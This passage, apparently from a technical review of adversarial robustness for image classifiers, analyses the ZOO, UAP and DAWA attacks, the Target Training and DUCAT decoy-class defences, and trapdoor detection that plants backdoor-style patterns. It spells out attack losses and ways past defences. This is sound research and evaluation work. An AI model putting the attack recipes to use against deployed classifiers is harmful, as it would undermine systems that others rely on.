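Here eᵢ selects the pixel value to change, and h is a small step, set to 0.0001 in the experiments. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. The attack saves queries by updating only 128 randomly chosen values at a time.

For the loss f, ZOO uses the gap between the logarithms of two probabilities, one for the correct class and one for its strongest rival. Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so that sum cancels out of the gap:

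log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The attacker thus recovers the same logit gap that Carlini-Wagner uses, without access to the logits. On ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Chen and colleagues fooled the classifier on every image in their untargeted tests. The average L2 change on CIFAR-10 was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single change that alters the predicted class of most images, instead of a separate change for each one. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds such a change, v, within a set size limit by going through a set of images one by one. If the current v already fools the network on an image, the procedure moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across a decision boundary, adds this to v, and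 shrinks v if it exceeds the limit. It makes several passes until v fools the network on enough of the images. On ImageNet photographs, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, single perturbations changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network.

UAP limits the size of its perturbation, but Lindqvist counts it among the attacks that minimise distance because each step of its construction is a minimum-perturbation search. She argues that each added change would only move an image from a real class to that class's decoy or back, and that the sum of many such changes would also be harmless.

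| Attack (2020) | CIFAR-10: Target Training | CIFAR-10: undefended | MNIST: Target Training | MNIST: undefended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZOO | 89.0% | 81.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| UAP | 86.8% | 17.2% | 98.6% | 42.1% |

UAP badly damaged the undefended networks and had no visible effect on the defended ones, whose accuracies match those on unaltered images almost exactly.

The ZOO results are much weaker evidence, because the attack hardly worked on the undefended networks either. It lowered their accuracy by about three points, whereas Chen and colleagues had reached a success rate of 100%. On MNIST the undefended network scored higher than the defended one. Lindqvist used the same numbers of steps and starting constant as Chen and colleagues, but she ran the version of the attack in IBM's public Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, on networks of a different design. Like them, she used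 200 random test images per dataset, which gives a score of 89.0% a sampling error of about two points either way. That score is therefore consistent with the 86.7% that the defended network reaches on unaltered images.

### Attacks that go past the nearest boundary

At κ = 40, the Carlini-Wagner attack requires the winning output to lead the original class by 40 logits, making it about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as probable. The resulting adversarial images lie well beyond the nearest decision boundary, so Lindqvist groups the attack with fixed-budget attacks as one that does not minimise distance. Plain copies of the images are of little use here because they keep the paired outputs nearly equal.

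For these attacks, the defender uses attacked images instead of copies. At every training step, she runs the attack on the batch against the current network and adds the resulting images under decoy labels. For example, a handwritten 3 keeps the label 3, and its attacked version gets the label 13. The aim is still to place decoy examples where the attack is likely to end, but the defender now has to know the attack and spend compute running it.

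This variant is very close to Lindqvist's adversarial training. Both train on the original images plus one attacked version of each, but here an attacked 3 is labelled 13 instead of 3, and the merging step later turns the 13 back into a 3. The network is no longer trained on identical images under two labels, so nothing forces the paired outputs towards one half, and it can learn to tell attacked images from clean ones.

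At κ = 40, the 2021 version of this variant was 76.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.1% for adversarial training and 7.9% with no defence. On MNIST it was slightly behind adversarial training, at 95.7% against 96.5%. Both defences lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, to 77.7% for Target Training and 77.4% for adversarial training, so the variant loses the accuracy gain on these images that came with plain copies.

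The lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 first appears in the 2021 results. In 2020 the two defences scored 77.7% and 77.4% on CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, and both scored 98.0% on MNIST. All four figures are identical to the accuracies Lindqvist reported in 2020 for the same networks on unaltered images. If they are correct, the attack had no effect on either defence in 2020, but a year later it lowered adversarial training's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points.

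The variant kept some protection against attacks that do minimise distance. In the 2020 experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on κ = 40 images scored 71.3% under Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 and 75.8% under DeepFool. Adversarial training on the same kind of images gave 12.3% and 13.2%.

Lindqvist also describes combining the two versions, which triples the batch. Each image appears once under its real label, once as a plain copy and once as an attacked picture, and the network has 3k outputs. The 3 would appear under the labels 3, 13 and 23, and the merging step would add all three probabilities. More attacks would require more sets of decoys. She gave no accuracies for the combined design.

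### Another account of adversarial training

Target Training led Lindqvist to question the usual explanation of why adversarial training works, which is that a network makes mistakes in regions where it has seen no examples, and adversarial training supplies those examples. This explanation goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They proposed finding these points by optimisation and training on them.

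Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried this with a fast single-step attack on MNIST in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Adversarial training reduced the share of attacked digits that their network misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and these still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits. Random noise also produces points near each image, but it usually barely affects the output because its contributions cancel out. They therefore compared adversarial training to a search for hard examples, which picks out the few nearby points that the network gets wrong.

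In 2021 Lindqvist proposed that adversarial training works by steering the attack towards the attacked images used in training. These lie close to the originals, so an attack that minimises distance would tend to converge on them. Exact copies serve this purpose better because their distance from the originals is zero, and on her networks they gave much higher accuracy against such attacks. She argued that exact copies cannot work by filling empty regions, the usual explanation for adversarial training, because they add no new points to the training data. She concluded that adversarial training "might" work for the same reason as Target Training.

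## What counts as a misclassification

An attack on a network with decoy classes can change which of the 2k outputs is largest, for example from chicken to chicken's decoy. It can also change the merged answer, for example from chicken to dog. Only a change in the merged answer does harm, because that is all the user sees. The minimal distances for these two changes can be very different.

Carlini and colleagues define minimal distance relative to a set of adversarial images, which the evaluator has to choose. The set may contain every misclassified image, or only those the classifier assigns to a particular wrong class. In malware detection, a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. For a classifier with a merging step, the set contains the images whose merged answer is wrong.

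Judging by the largest output instead gives odd results even before any attack. Lindqvist printed the probabilities for ten CIFAR-10 images. For four of them, the decoy already had the largest output, so they would count as errors with a minimal distance of zero even though the merged answer was right.

The same distinction matters for ordinary labels that fall into groups. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 classes into broad groups such as vehicles and ran an untargeted fixed-budget attack on an ordinary network. Of the attacked pictures that ended up in a wrong class, 80% stayed within the right group, as when a ship was classified as an airplane, compared with 84% of the network's errors on unaltered pictures. To find errors between groups, they had to aim a targeted attack at each class outside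 the right group in turn. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) also describes two attacks with different stopping rules, one for a change of group and one for a change of class within the group. A real class and its decoy form a group of two, and an untargeted attack on all 2k outputs usually ends inside that group.

### The argument for copies, step by step

Most steps of Lindqvist's argument are correct on their own. Many untargeted attacks minimise the size of the change plus a loss on some wrong label, and no image is closer to the original than the original itself. But the second point is true for every classifier, whether or not its training included copies, so the copies do not affect the distance term. The argument therefore depends on how they affect the loss term.

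If an attack's success criterion counts the decoy as a wrong label, the attack will tend to stop there, harmlessly. But Lindqvist counts the decoy as a wrong label when she explains where the attack goes, and as a right label when she explains why the result is harmless.

An attacker who wants a wrong merged answer leaves the decoy off the list of wrong labels. The best remaining candidate is another class, such as dog for a picture of a chicken. Like an ordinary network, the network gives dog a probability near zero on most pictures. The attack therefore has to change the picture until dog's probability exceeds chicken's, and the copies don't make that any harder.

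### What the training loss rewards

The copies could still help if training on them moved the boundaries between real classes. The following derivation uses the published procedure to work out whether the training loss encourages this, but it does not appear in Lindqvist's papers.

Take a picture of class i, and let sᵢ and sᵢ₊ₖ be the probabilities that the network gives to the real class and its decoy. The loss is −log sᵢ on the original and −log sᵢ₊ₖ on the copy. Now let p = sᵢ + sᵢ₊ₖ be the merged probability, and r = sᵢ/p the real class's share of it. Then sᵢ = pr and sᵢ₊ₖ = p(1 − r), so the total loss on the two copies is

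−log sᵢ − log sᵢ₊ₖ = −2 log p − log r(1 − r)

The term −2 log p is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the merged classes, counted twice because the picture appears twice. The term −log r(1 − r) depends only on how the pair divides its probability. It is smallest at r = ½, where it equals log 4, or about 0.69 per copy, which is the minimum loss of ln 2 from the previous section.

Both terms of the loss use only unaltered images. One is the same cross-entropy that an undefended network minimises on those images, and the other only pushes each pair towards an even split. Neither term rewards the network for moving the boundary between chicken and dog further from a picture of a chicken. Adversarial training differs because its loss includes the worst picture that the attack can find nearby.

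Duplicating the last layer's weights in a trained ten-output network satisfies the extra term perfectly without further training, because every decoy then has the same logit as its real class. Each pair splits the original class's probability equally, so the merged probabilities and the minimal distances for the merged answer are unchanged on every possible image. Yet an untargeted attack that treats the decoy as a rival starts from a tie on the original image and needs no perturbation.

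This does not prove that a network trained on copies has the same boundaries as an undefended one. Both terms of the Target Training loss train the same layers, so learning to split the pairs evenly could alter the features that separate chickens from dogs. Ma and colleagues use a similar factorisation, in which the probability of a class is the probability of its group times the probability of the class within that group, but they train separate networks for the two factors, which rules out this interaction.

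There is also some evidence that the copies raise accuracy on unaltered images. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, found a gain of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, which an even split alone would not explain. One possible cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. The two copies of a picture pass through with different parts switched off, so each step averages over two random versions of the network. A useful control would be a ten-output network trained on duplicated batches with the correct label on both copies, but Lindqvist does not report one.

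Such side effects might move the real boundaries outwards or inwards. Testing this would require measuring minimal distances for the merged answer on both the defended and the undefended network. Lindqvist reports accuracies instead, and nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of Target Training. Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed the later defence with dummy classes in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), but the only earlier work on such classes they name is a method for improving ordinary accuracy.

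### An example with four outputs

Suppose a classifier has two real classes, cat and dog, each with a decoy, and gives these outputs for a picture of a cat:

| Output | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 4.00 | 0.496 |
| cat's decoy | 3.98 | 0.486 |
| dog | 0 | 0.009 |
| dog's decoy | 0 | 0.009 |

An untargeted attack on the four outputs only has to close the 0.02 gap between the logits of cat and its decoy. An attack on the merged answer has to overcome a margin of 3.99, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the merged probabilities, 0.982 for cat and 0.018 for dog. If the decoy's logit rises to 4.01 and the others stay the same, the attack on the four outputs succeeds, even though the merged margin grows slightly, to about 4.005.

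To convert a gap between logits into a distance between images, DeepFool's formula divides the gap by the rate at which it closes as the image changes. Training pushes the cat and decoy outputs together, so the gap between them may close slowly. But the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 4.00 and the decoy logit by only 0.02, so the boundary with the decoy is nearer unless its gap closes at less than 1/200 of the rate of the gap to dog.

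Lindqvist's printed probabilities show the same pattern in a trained network. For a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, the ship class led its own decoy by only 0.17 logits. Truck, the nearest other class, and its decoy each had a probability of 0.004, so with each class and its decoy merged, ship led truck by about 4.8 logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack raised the merged probability of ship, the correct class, from 0.992 to 0.996.

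The largest gap within a pair among the MNIST digits was only 1.24 logits, for a three. Its other outputs all rounded to zero, so the merged margin was at least 6.9. Ten pictures from each dataset are too few to show how often this happens, but the high accuracies under attack suggest that it is the usual outcome.

### An attack on the merged answer

For Target Training, the attacker should minimise the size of the change while bringing this margin below zero:

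M(x′) = log(exp z_y + exp z_y₊ₖ) − max over j ≠ y of log(exp zⱼ + exp zⱼ₊ₖ)

where y is the correct class, j runs over the other real classes, and z stands for the logits of x′. The Carlini-Wagner attack can use M in place of its usual gap between logits, with no other change to the method. In the four-output example, M starts at 3.99, and raising the decoy only makes it larger. The attack has to lower both cat outputs relative to the dog outputs.

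Yu and colleagues used a similar margin to roughly halve the measured robust accuracy of the later defence. That defence's merging step takes the largest single output instead of adding the pairs, so they compared the larger logit of the correct pair with the largest logit outside it. The two margins differ by at most log 2 (about 0.69) and are equal when the two logits in every pair are equal.

A targeted attack towards each of the other real classes would serve much the same purpose. Lindqvist acknowledged in 2020 that targeted attacks might defeat Target Training, but she excluded them from her threat model. A threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. She included targeted attacks in 2021, using a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The defended CIFAR-10 network kept 82.8% accuracy under the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at κ = 0.

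Under targeted attack, Lindqvist's undefended network kept an accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 84.3% under no attack. At κ = 40, its accuracy rose to 85.7%. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones. A fault in how the attacks were run seems more likely, because Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack had succeeded on every MNIST digit they tried with random targets, whereas Lindqvist's undefended MNIST network still classified 98.3% of digits correctly under attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking first that an attack works on a similar undefended model. Lindqvist's targeted attack did not, so its failure against Target Training is not evidence that the defence works.

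### The "adaptive" attack of 2021

Lindqvist also tested what she called an adaptive attack, which removes the merging layer, generates adversarial examples on the remaining 20-output network, and then tests them on the complete classifier. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 84.7% under Carlini-Wagner L2 at κ = 0 and 86.6% under DeepFool, and she concluded that the defence withstands the attack.

But removing the layer makes the decoys count as wrong answers again, and it is hard to think of a change that would help the defence more. An attacker who knows about the merging step should keep it in the attack, which would be easy because adding pairs of probabilities does not interfere with gradients. Such an attack fits Lindqvist's assumption of an untargeted, gradient-based attacker who knows the defence.

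*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes similar problems in other defences. The researchers circumvented all 13 defences they examined, although almost all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks. One of these defences compresses each picture before classifying it. Its designers had attacked the classifier without the compression, then shown that compressing the attacked pictures made them harmless. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack and fooled the defended MNIST classifier with a median change of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended one.

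Removing part of a defence can be the right choice in other cases. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that combines several networks through an error-correcting code, and they removed some operations that made the gradients numerically unstable. They kept the step that turns the networks' outputs into a final class, so they were still aiming for a wrong final class.

They also warn against losses that are poor proxies for success, because even a perfect optimiser will fail with them. Lindqvist's results show a sign of this. In 2020, she ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack for 100,000 iterations instead of 1,000, and the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.6% to 86.2%. She took this as evidence that the defence was working as intended, but a longer search normally finds at least as many errors. Here the longer search probably just settled closer to the boundary with the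 decoy, which leaves the merged answer safer.

The main L2 results from 2021 are within 0.1 points of the adaptive attack's results. This suggests that the ordinary attacks had also worked on the 20 outputs, although some L∞ attacks on the complete network were far more effective.

### An attacker who does not know about the merging step

The best reply for the defence is that it still deflects an attacker who does not know about the merging step. Wang and colleagues make this case for their own defence, arguing that white-box knowledge covers the network's design, parameters, gradients and training data, but not a step applied to its outputs outside the network. The defender can also shuffle the outputs so that a decoy's position does not reveal its real class, and 20 outputs can be paired in about 655 million ways.

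The pairing meets only one of Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret. It is easy to replace, since the defender can reorder the outputs, but in Target Training it is also very easy to extract. The two highest probabilities normally belong to a real class and its decoy, so an attacker who can see the outputs needs only one ordinary picture of each class. The probabilities Lindqvist printed for ten MNIST digits reveal all ten pairs. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could infer the pairing in their defence through repeated queries, and that the doubled number of outputs would be visible.

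Hiding the outputs does not solve the problem either, because some black-box attacks need only the final class. That class is the merged answer, and these attacks would keep searching until it was wrong. Secrecy therefore helps mainly against someone who has obtained the network's parameters, for example from a leaked file, but cannot query the complete system and does not infer the defence from the 20 outputs of a ten-class network. Carlini and colleagues describe resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that does not show resistance to stronger attacks.

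An attacker who doesn't know about the decoys can still transfer adversarial examples from an undefended network. Lindqvist tested this in 2020 with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. At κ = 0, the defended CIFAR-10 network classified 69.9% of the pictures correctly. Such pictures lie just past the undefended network's boundary, so many would fail against any separately trained network. At κ = 40, which produces high-confidence examples, accuracy fell to 34.7% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 95.1% on MNIST. In the 2021 results, CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher at κ = 0 (84.7%) but almost the same at κ = 40 (35.8%).

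## Decoy classes combined with adversarial training

Target Training on plain copies uses only unaltered images, so moving the boundary between two real classes never lowers its loss. Wang and colleagues added attacked images in DUCAT (Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training), which appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2025. Like Target Training, DUCAT pairs each real class with a decoy, but it uses the decoys mainly for images that a fixed-budget attack has altered during training.

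### Images that defeat every method

Wang and colleagues put the usual cost of adversarial training at more than ten points of accuracy on unaltered images. They suspect that the cost arises because the network has to learn attacked and unaltered pictures as one class. To see how often this fails, they trained the same mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with four established methods:

- PGD adversarial training is the method of Mądry and colleagues. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a fixed-budget attack that repeatedly steps up the slope of the loss and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the budget.
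- TRADES penalises the network when its outputs for the attacked and the unaltered image differ.
- MART is a development of TRADES that treats images the network already gets wrong separately.
- Consistency training asks for similar outputs after attacks on two differently cropped or flipped copies of an image.

Under a ten-step PGD attack, each network misclassified between 46% and 48% of the test images. For more than 80% of the test set, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed, and up to 40% of the attacked images defeated every method. An attacked image that fooled the network it was made for usually fooled the other three as well.

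Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring a network to give an image and its attacked version the same label is too demanding. But the four networks also had the same design, training images and attack budget, and some images may lie too close to another class for a network of this size to separate. A later paper by two of the same researchers, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025), found that the attacked images that still fool a robust network are already learned better than the ones it resists, by a measure they call perception consistency. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these images are too difficult to learn under their original label.

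### Two-hot labels

DUCAT's labels can divide their probability between a real class and its decoy, which Wang and colleagues call "two-hot". Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control the division:

| Image | Probability on the real class | Probability on the decoy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | β₁ = 0.75 | 1 − β₁ = 0.25 |
| Attacked | 1 − β₂ = 0 | β₂ = 1 |

At these recommended values, only the unaltered image has a divided label. With equal weight on both images, the loss for a picture of class y is

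½ [ −0.75 log p_y − 0.25 log p_y₊ₖ ] + ½ [ −log p′_y₊ₖ ]

where p stands for the probabilities on the unaltered image and p′ for those on the attacked one. On a perfectly learned unaltered chicken, the real class gets 0.75 and the decoy 0.25, a lead of log 3, or about 1.1 logits. All other outputs are close to zero. The decoy is therefore much the strongest rival, though it no longer ties with the real class as in Target Training.

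The second half of DUCAT's loss can be split into a merged part and a within-pair part, as in the previous section. This split shows that it includes the ordinary cross-entropy for the merged class on an attacked image, which Target Training on copies lacks. DUCAT is thus a form of adversarial training, and its loss rewards the network for keeping attacked chicken images out of the cat and dog classes.

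Wang and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 for 130 epochs, or passes through the data, using ordinary adversarial training for the first 105 and then adding the decoy classes. When they added the decoys at epoch 100, robust accuracy was up to 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under the PGD attack used in training. Waiting until epoch 120 left the network too little time to learn the new classes. They cut the training step size tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105, so a network that starts on the decoys at epoch 105 learns them entirely in very small steps. They also suggest adding DUCAT to a finished robust network for a few more epochs. DUCAT adds less than 20% to training time.

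### Taking the largest output

DUCAT's merging step finds the largest of the 2k outputs and, if it belongs to a decoy, returns the paired real class. A decoy answer can also serve as a warning that somebody may have altered the image. Target Training instead adds up each pair, and the two rules can disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Take an attacked picture of a chicken:

| Output | Logit | Probability |
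| --- | --- | --- |
| chicken | 2.0 | 0.306 |
| chicken's decoy | 2.0 | 0.306 |
| cat | 2.2 | 0.373 |
| cat's decoy | −1.0 | 0.015 |

The largest single output is for cat, so DUCAT misclassifies the image. Target Training adds the two outputs in each pair, which gives 0.61 for chicken and 0.39 for cat, so it still answers chicken. An evaluator therefore has to count attack successes with the rule that the defence uses.

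### Hard labels and the training attack

Wang and colleagues also tried DUCAT with both settings at 1, which assigned unaltered images entirely to the real classes and attacked images entirely to the decoys. The network scored very well on unaltered images and under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that the network had memorised the images produced by one attack and learned no robustness to others.

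Lindqvist used these hard labels against attacks that go past the nearest boundary. She assumed that the attack at test time would be of the same kind as the one in training. Her result of 76.4% at κ = 40 on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the sort of test that Wang and colleagues' hard-label network also passed. In 2020 her network did keep more than 70% accuracy under two attacks it had not trained on, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, but those attacks may only have reached the boundary with the decoy.

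Hard labels do not always lead to collapse. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, used them from the start of training, on a larger network, and aimed each training attack at a randomly chosen class outside the image's own pair. On CIFAR-10 the network classified 95.01% of unaltered images correctly, almost as many as an undefended one (95.43%). With the merging step included in the attacks, robust accuracy was 54.61% under PGD and 40.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.46% and 51.52% for ordinary adversarial training. The drop of more than 14 points from PGD to AutoAttack looks like a milder form of the same problem, and Levi and Kontorovich attribute it to the decoys having learned only from PGD images. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the team that later broke DUCAT cites this work.

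Wang and colleagues argue that two-hot labels raised DUCAT's score under AutoAttack by stopping the network from memorising the training attack. Another possibility is that the labels draw attacks towards the decoy. With hard labels, the network assigns almost no probability to the decoy class for an unaltered image of a chicken, so an unfamiliar attack is not particularly likely to move the image towards it. With 0.25 on the decoy, nearly any attack that treats the decoy as a wrong answer will move the image towards it, whether or not the network was trained against that attack. In that case the labels would raise the score under AutoAttack but do little against an attacker who avoids the decoy.

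### The reported gains

DUCAT raised the accuracy of PGD adversarial training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.92% to 88.81%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Defences normally lose some accuracy on unaltered images when they gain robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the best robust accuracy had risen by only about a point a year since 2018. They also report gains under L2 attacks. DUCAT improved consistency training almost as much as it improved PGD training. With TRADES, it added half a point under AutoAttack but lost two points on unaltered images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the different way TRADES generates its attacked images.

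On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, decoy classes helped almost entirely on unaltered images. Adding them to PGD training raised accuracy on those images from 56.56% to 70.71%, but raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 25.02% to 25.20%.

Two of the supplementary tests look less favourable to DUCAT in hindsight. In one, the attacker had to reach a particular wrong class, picked at random, so stopping at the image's own decoy did not help. DUCAT's advantage disappeared. The PGD version scored 70.23% with decoys and 73.02% without, whereas decoys had given it a 13-point lead under the untargeted form of the same attack. Wang and colleagues stress that targeted attacks did less damage overall than untargeted ones, so a real attacker would still choose an untargeted attack. That holds for a single random target, but an attacker can also try all nine wrong classes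 in turn and use whichever attempt succeeds.

The other test varied the perturbation limit. At 32/255, four times the usual limit, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.39% for plain PGD training and 6.74% for the DUCAT version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network having better learned how attacked images differ from unaltered ones. A decoy that kept diverting the attack at larger limits would also produce this pattern.

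### An attack on both members of the pair

In March 2026 Yu and colleagues published an attack designed for DUCAT, the Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA). It begins by correcting the definition of success. An attacked image x′ counts only if

max(z_y, z_y₊ₖ) − max over i outside {y, y + k} of zᵢ < 0

that is, if some output outside the pair beats both the real class and its decoy.

This margin is awkward to use directly as a loss, because it depends on only one member of the pair at a time. An attack that follows it pushes the chicken output down until the decoy takes the lead, then pushes the decoy down until chicken leads again. DAWA works on both at once by maximising a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses:

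α · CE(z/g, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/g, y + k), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_y₊ₖ)))

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the stated label, and g is the gap between the two largest logits. Dividing by g keeps rounding errors from swamping the gradient. The weight α shifts towards whichever of the real class and its decoy has the larger logit, and c sets how sharply it shifts. The PGD version of DUCAT was most vulnerable at c of about 2. At that value, a real class that leads its decoy by 1.1 logits, as it would on an unaltered image the model had learned perfectly, gets a weight of 0.9 and the decoy gets 0.1. When the two tie, each gets 0.5. A very large c, which makes the weight switch abruptly from one output to the other, weakened the attack.

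Without the division by g, and with c = 1, α is exactly the real class's share of the pair's probability. The weighted sum then has the same gradient with respect to the logits as −log(p_y + p_y₊ₖ), the ordinary cross-entropy for the merged class. An evaluator could therefore have followed nearly the same gradient as this loss by summing the pairs and running a standard attack.

The basic version of DAWA takes 100 steps. A longer version takes 1,000 and adds attacks aimed at each of the other classes and their decoys. Yu and colleagues tested both on Wang and colleagues' networks:

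| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | AutoAttack, without decoys | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA (100 steps), with DUCAT | DAWA (1,000 steps), with DUCAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

Under DAWA, every DUCAT network scored below the AutoAttack result for the same method without decoys, by 17 points for PGD training and by 7 for MART. AutoAttack may slightly overstate the robustness of the networks without decoys too, but hardly by that much. The methods that had seemed to gain the most from decoys lost the most under DAWA. On CIFAR-100, the PGD version fell to 10.55% and the MART version to 17.33%, against about 25% for both methods without decoys. Yu and colleagues did not test the TRADES version.

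Most of the fall comes from the change of loss rather than extra computation. Yu and colleagues ran several attacks with the same 100 steps, step sizes and momentum. The attack most similar to DAWA, which divides the logits in the same way but uses only the real class's label, left the PGD version at 65.14%, about twice DAWA's figure. A fixed-budget attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss left it at 73.03%. The strongest rival class in that loss is usually the decoy on these networks. DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

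The caption of a chart in the same paper has different numbers for the PGD version: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% after 100 steps of DAWA and 26.42% after 1,000. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table's AutoAttack scores are identical to the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues published, so the caption may describe a single network. The robust accuracy of this version is below 30% in both sets of figures.

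It is less clear why DUCAT leaves a network weaker than the method it builds on does. One possible reason is that training attacks start to end in the decoys once these exist, so the network sees fewer images from near the genuine boundaries. Levi and Kontorovich mention this risk as a reason for aiming their training attacks at other classes. But when they trained with untargeted attacks instead, robust accuracy rose from 40.08% to 44.13%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.01% to 92.18%. This suggests that the trade-off between robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images may explain more of DUCAT's weakness than the diverted training attacks do.

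Decoys could still be useful to someone willing to accept less robustness in exchange for higher accuracy on unaltered images. By changing the weight on attacked images, Levi and Kontorovich obtained results ranging from 96.81% accuracy on unaltered images with 18.40% robust accuracy to 92.56% with 45.91%. TRADES could not match their accuracy on unaltered images without losing nearly all its robustness. None of the decoy settings reached the 51.52% robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

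All of DAWA's published results are for fixed-budget L∞ attacks at 8/255. A successful attack shows that an image's minimal distance for the merged answer is at most 8/255, and the PGD version establishes this for at least 70% of the test images. But Yu and colleagues did not measure average or median distances or test other norms. Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a version of DUCAT designed to withstand the attack.

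### Whether the attacker knows the merging step

Wang and colleagues could answer that DAWA uses information a white-box attacker lacks, because the definition of white-box knowledge under which they tested DUCAT leaves out the merging step. They attribute this definition to earlier papers, including those of Szegedy and Goodfellow. Under it, the 58.61% is a proper white-box result. Yu and colleagues do not argue the point and treat the pairing as known.

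But queries can reveal the pairing, as Wang and colleagues concede, and an attacker who has the parameters can run them without touching the deployed system. The attacker doesn't have to work out which class in the pair is the decoy, since DAWA treats the two symmetrically. The information allowed under the definition is therefore enough to recover the pairing, which the definition excludes, and the relevant figure for an attacker who takes this small step is 29.52%.

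Levi and Kontorovich had faced the same question two years earlier and measured how much protection the secret provided. They ran AutoAttack on their own defence, simulating three attackers who all had the network's parameters. SVHN, the third dataset, consists of photographs of house numbers.

| What the attacker does about the merging step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
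| Ignores it | 50.31% | 23.16% | 56.60% |
| Knows that there is one and guesses the rule | 47.82% | 20.87% | 48.58% |
| Knows the rule and includes it in the attack | 40.08% | 18.17% | 40.49% |

They consider the best-informed attacker the least realistic, because a defender might publish the network without the merging step or change the rule at any time. They still used this attacker for their main results, so those results don't depend on secrecy.

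Changing the rule offers little protection. Averaging a pair always gives the same answer as summing it, since the average is half the sum. Levi and Kontorovich found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.3 points whether the defence summed, averaged or took the largest output, provided the attacker knew which. On SVHN, summing gave 4.5 points lower robust accuracy than taking the largest. An attacker who does not know the rule can try to raise a wrong output more than log 2 (about 0.69) logits above both outputs in the correct pair. Its probability is then larger than theirs combined, so the final answer is wrong under all three rules.

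## Trapdoors planted in the training data

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) aim to detect attacks, whereas a decoy class keeps the classification correct when an attack reaches it. They train a network to respond strongly to a pattern they choose, expect attacks to exploit that response, and reject any image that produces it. They call the planted weakness a trapdoor and compare it to a honeypot, a computer that network administrators leave exposed to catch intruders.

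### Planting the pattern and recognising it

The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which somebody tampers with the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever a secret trigger appears in a picture. Here the defender plants the trigger. To protect the class "dog", the defender takes five steps:

1. Choose a pattern, such as a square of 6×6 pixels with random values.
2. Blend it faintly into randomly chosen training images of other classes, and label the results "dog". A pixel value x under a pattern value v becomes 0.9x + 0.1v, so a pixel at 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.55.
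3. Train the network on the original and the patterned images together.
4. Run many patterned images through the finished network, record the activations (the numbers that its neurons put out) just before softmax, and average them. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
5. Compare the activations of each new image with the signature, and flag the image if they are too similar.

The training loss has one term for each kind of image,

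L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + Δ, t)

where Δ is the trapdoor, t is the protected class and λ sets the weight of the patterned images.

For the comparison, Shan and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(h(x), S) = h(x)·S / (‖h(x)‖ ‖S‖)

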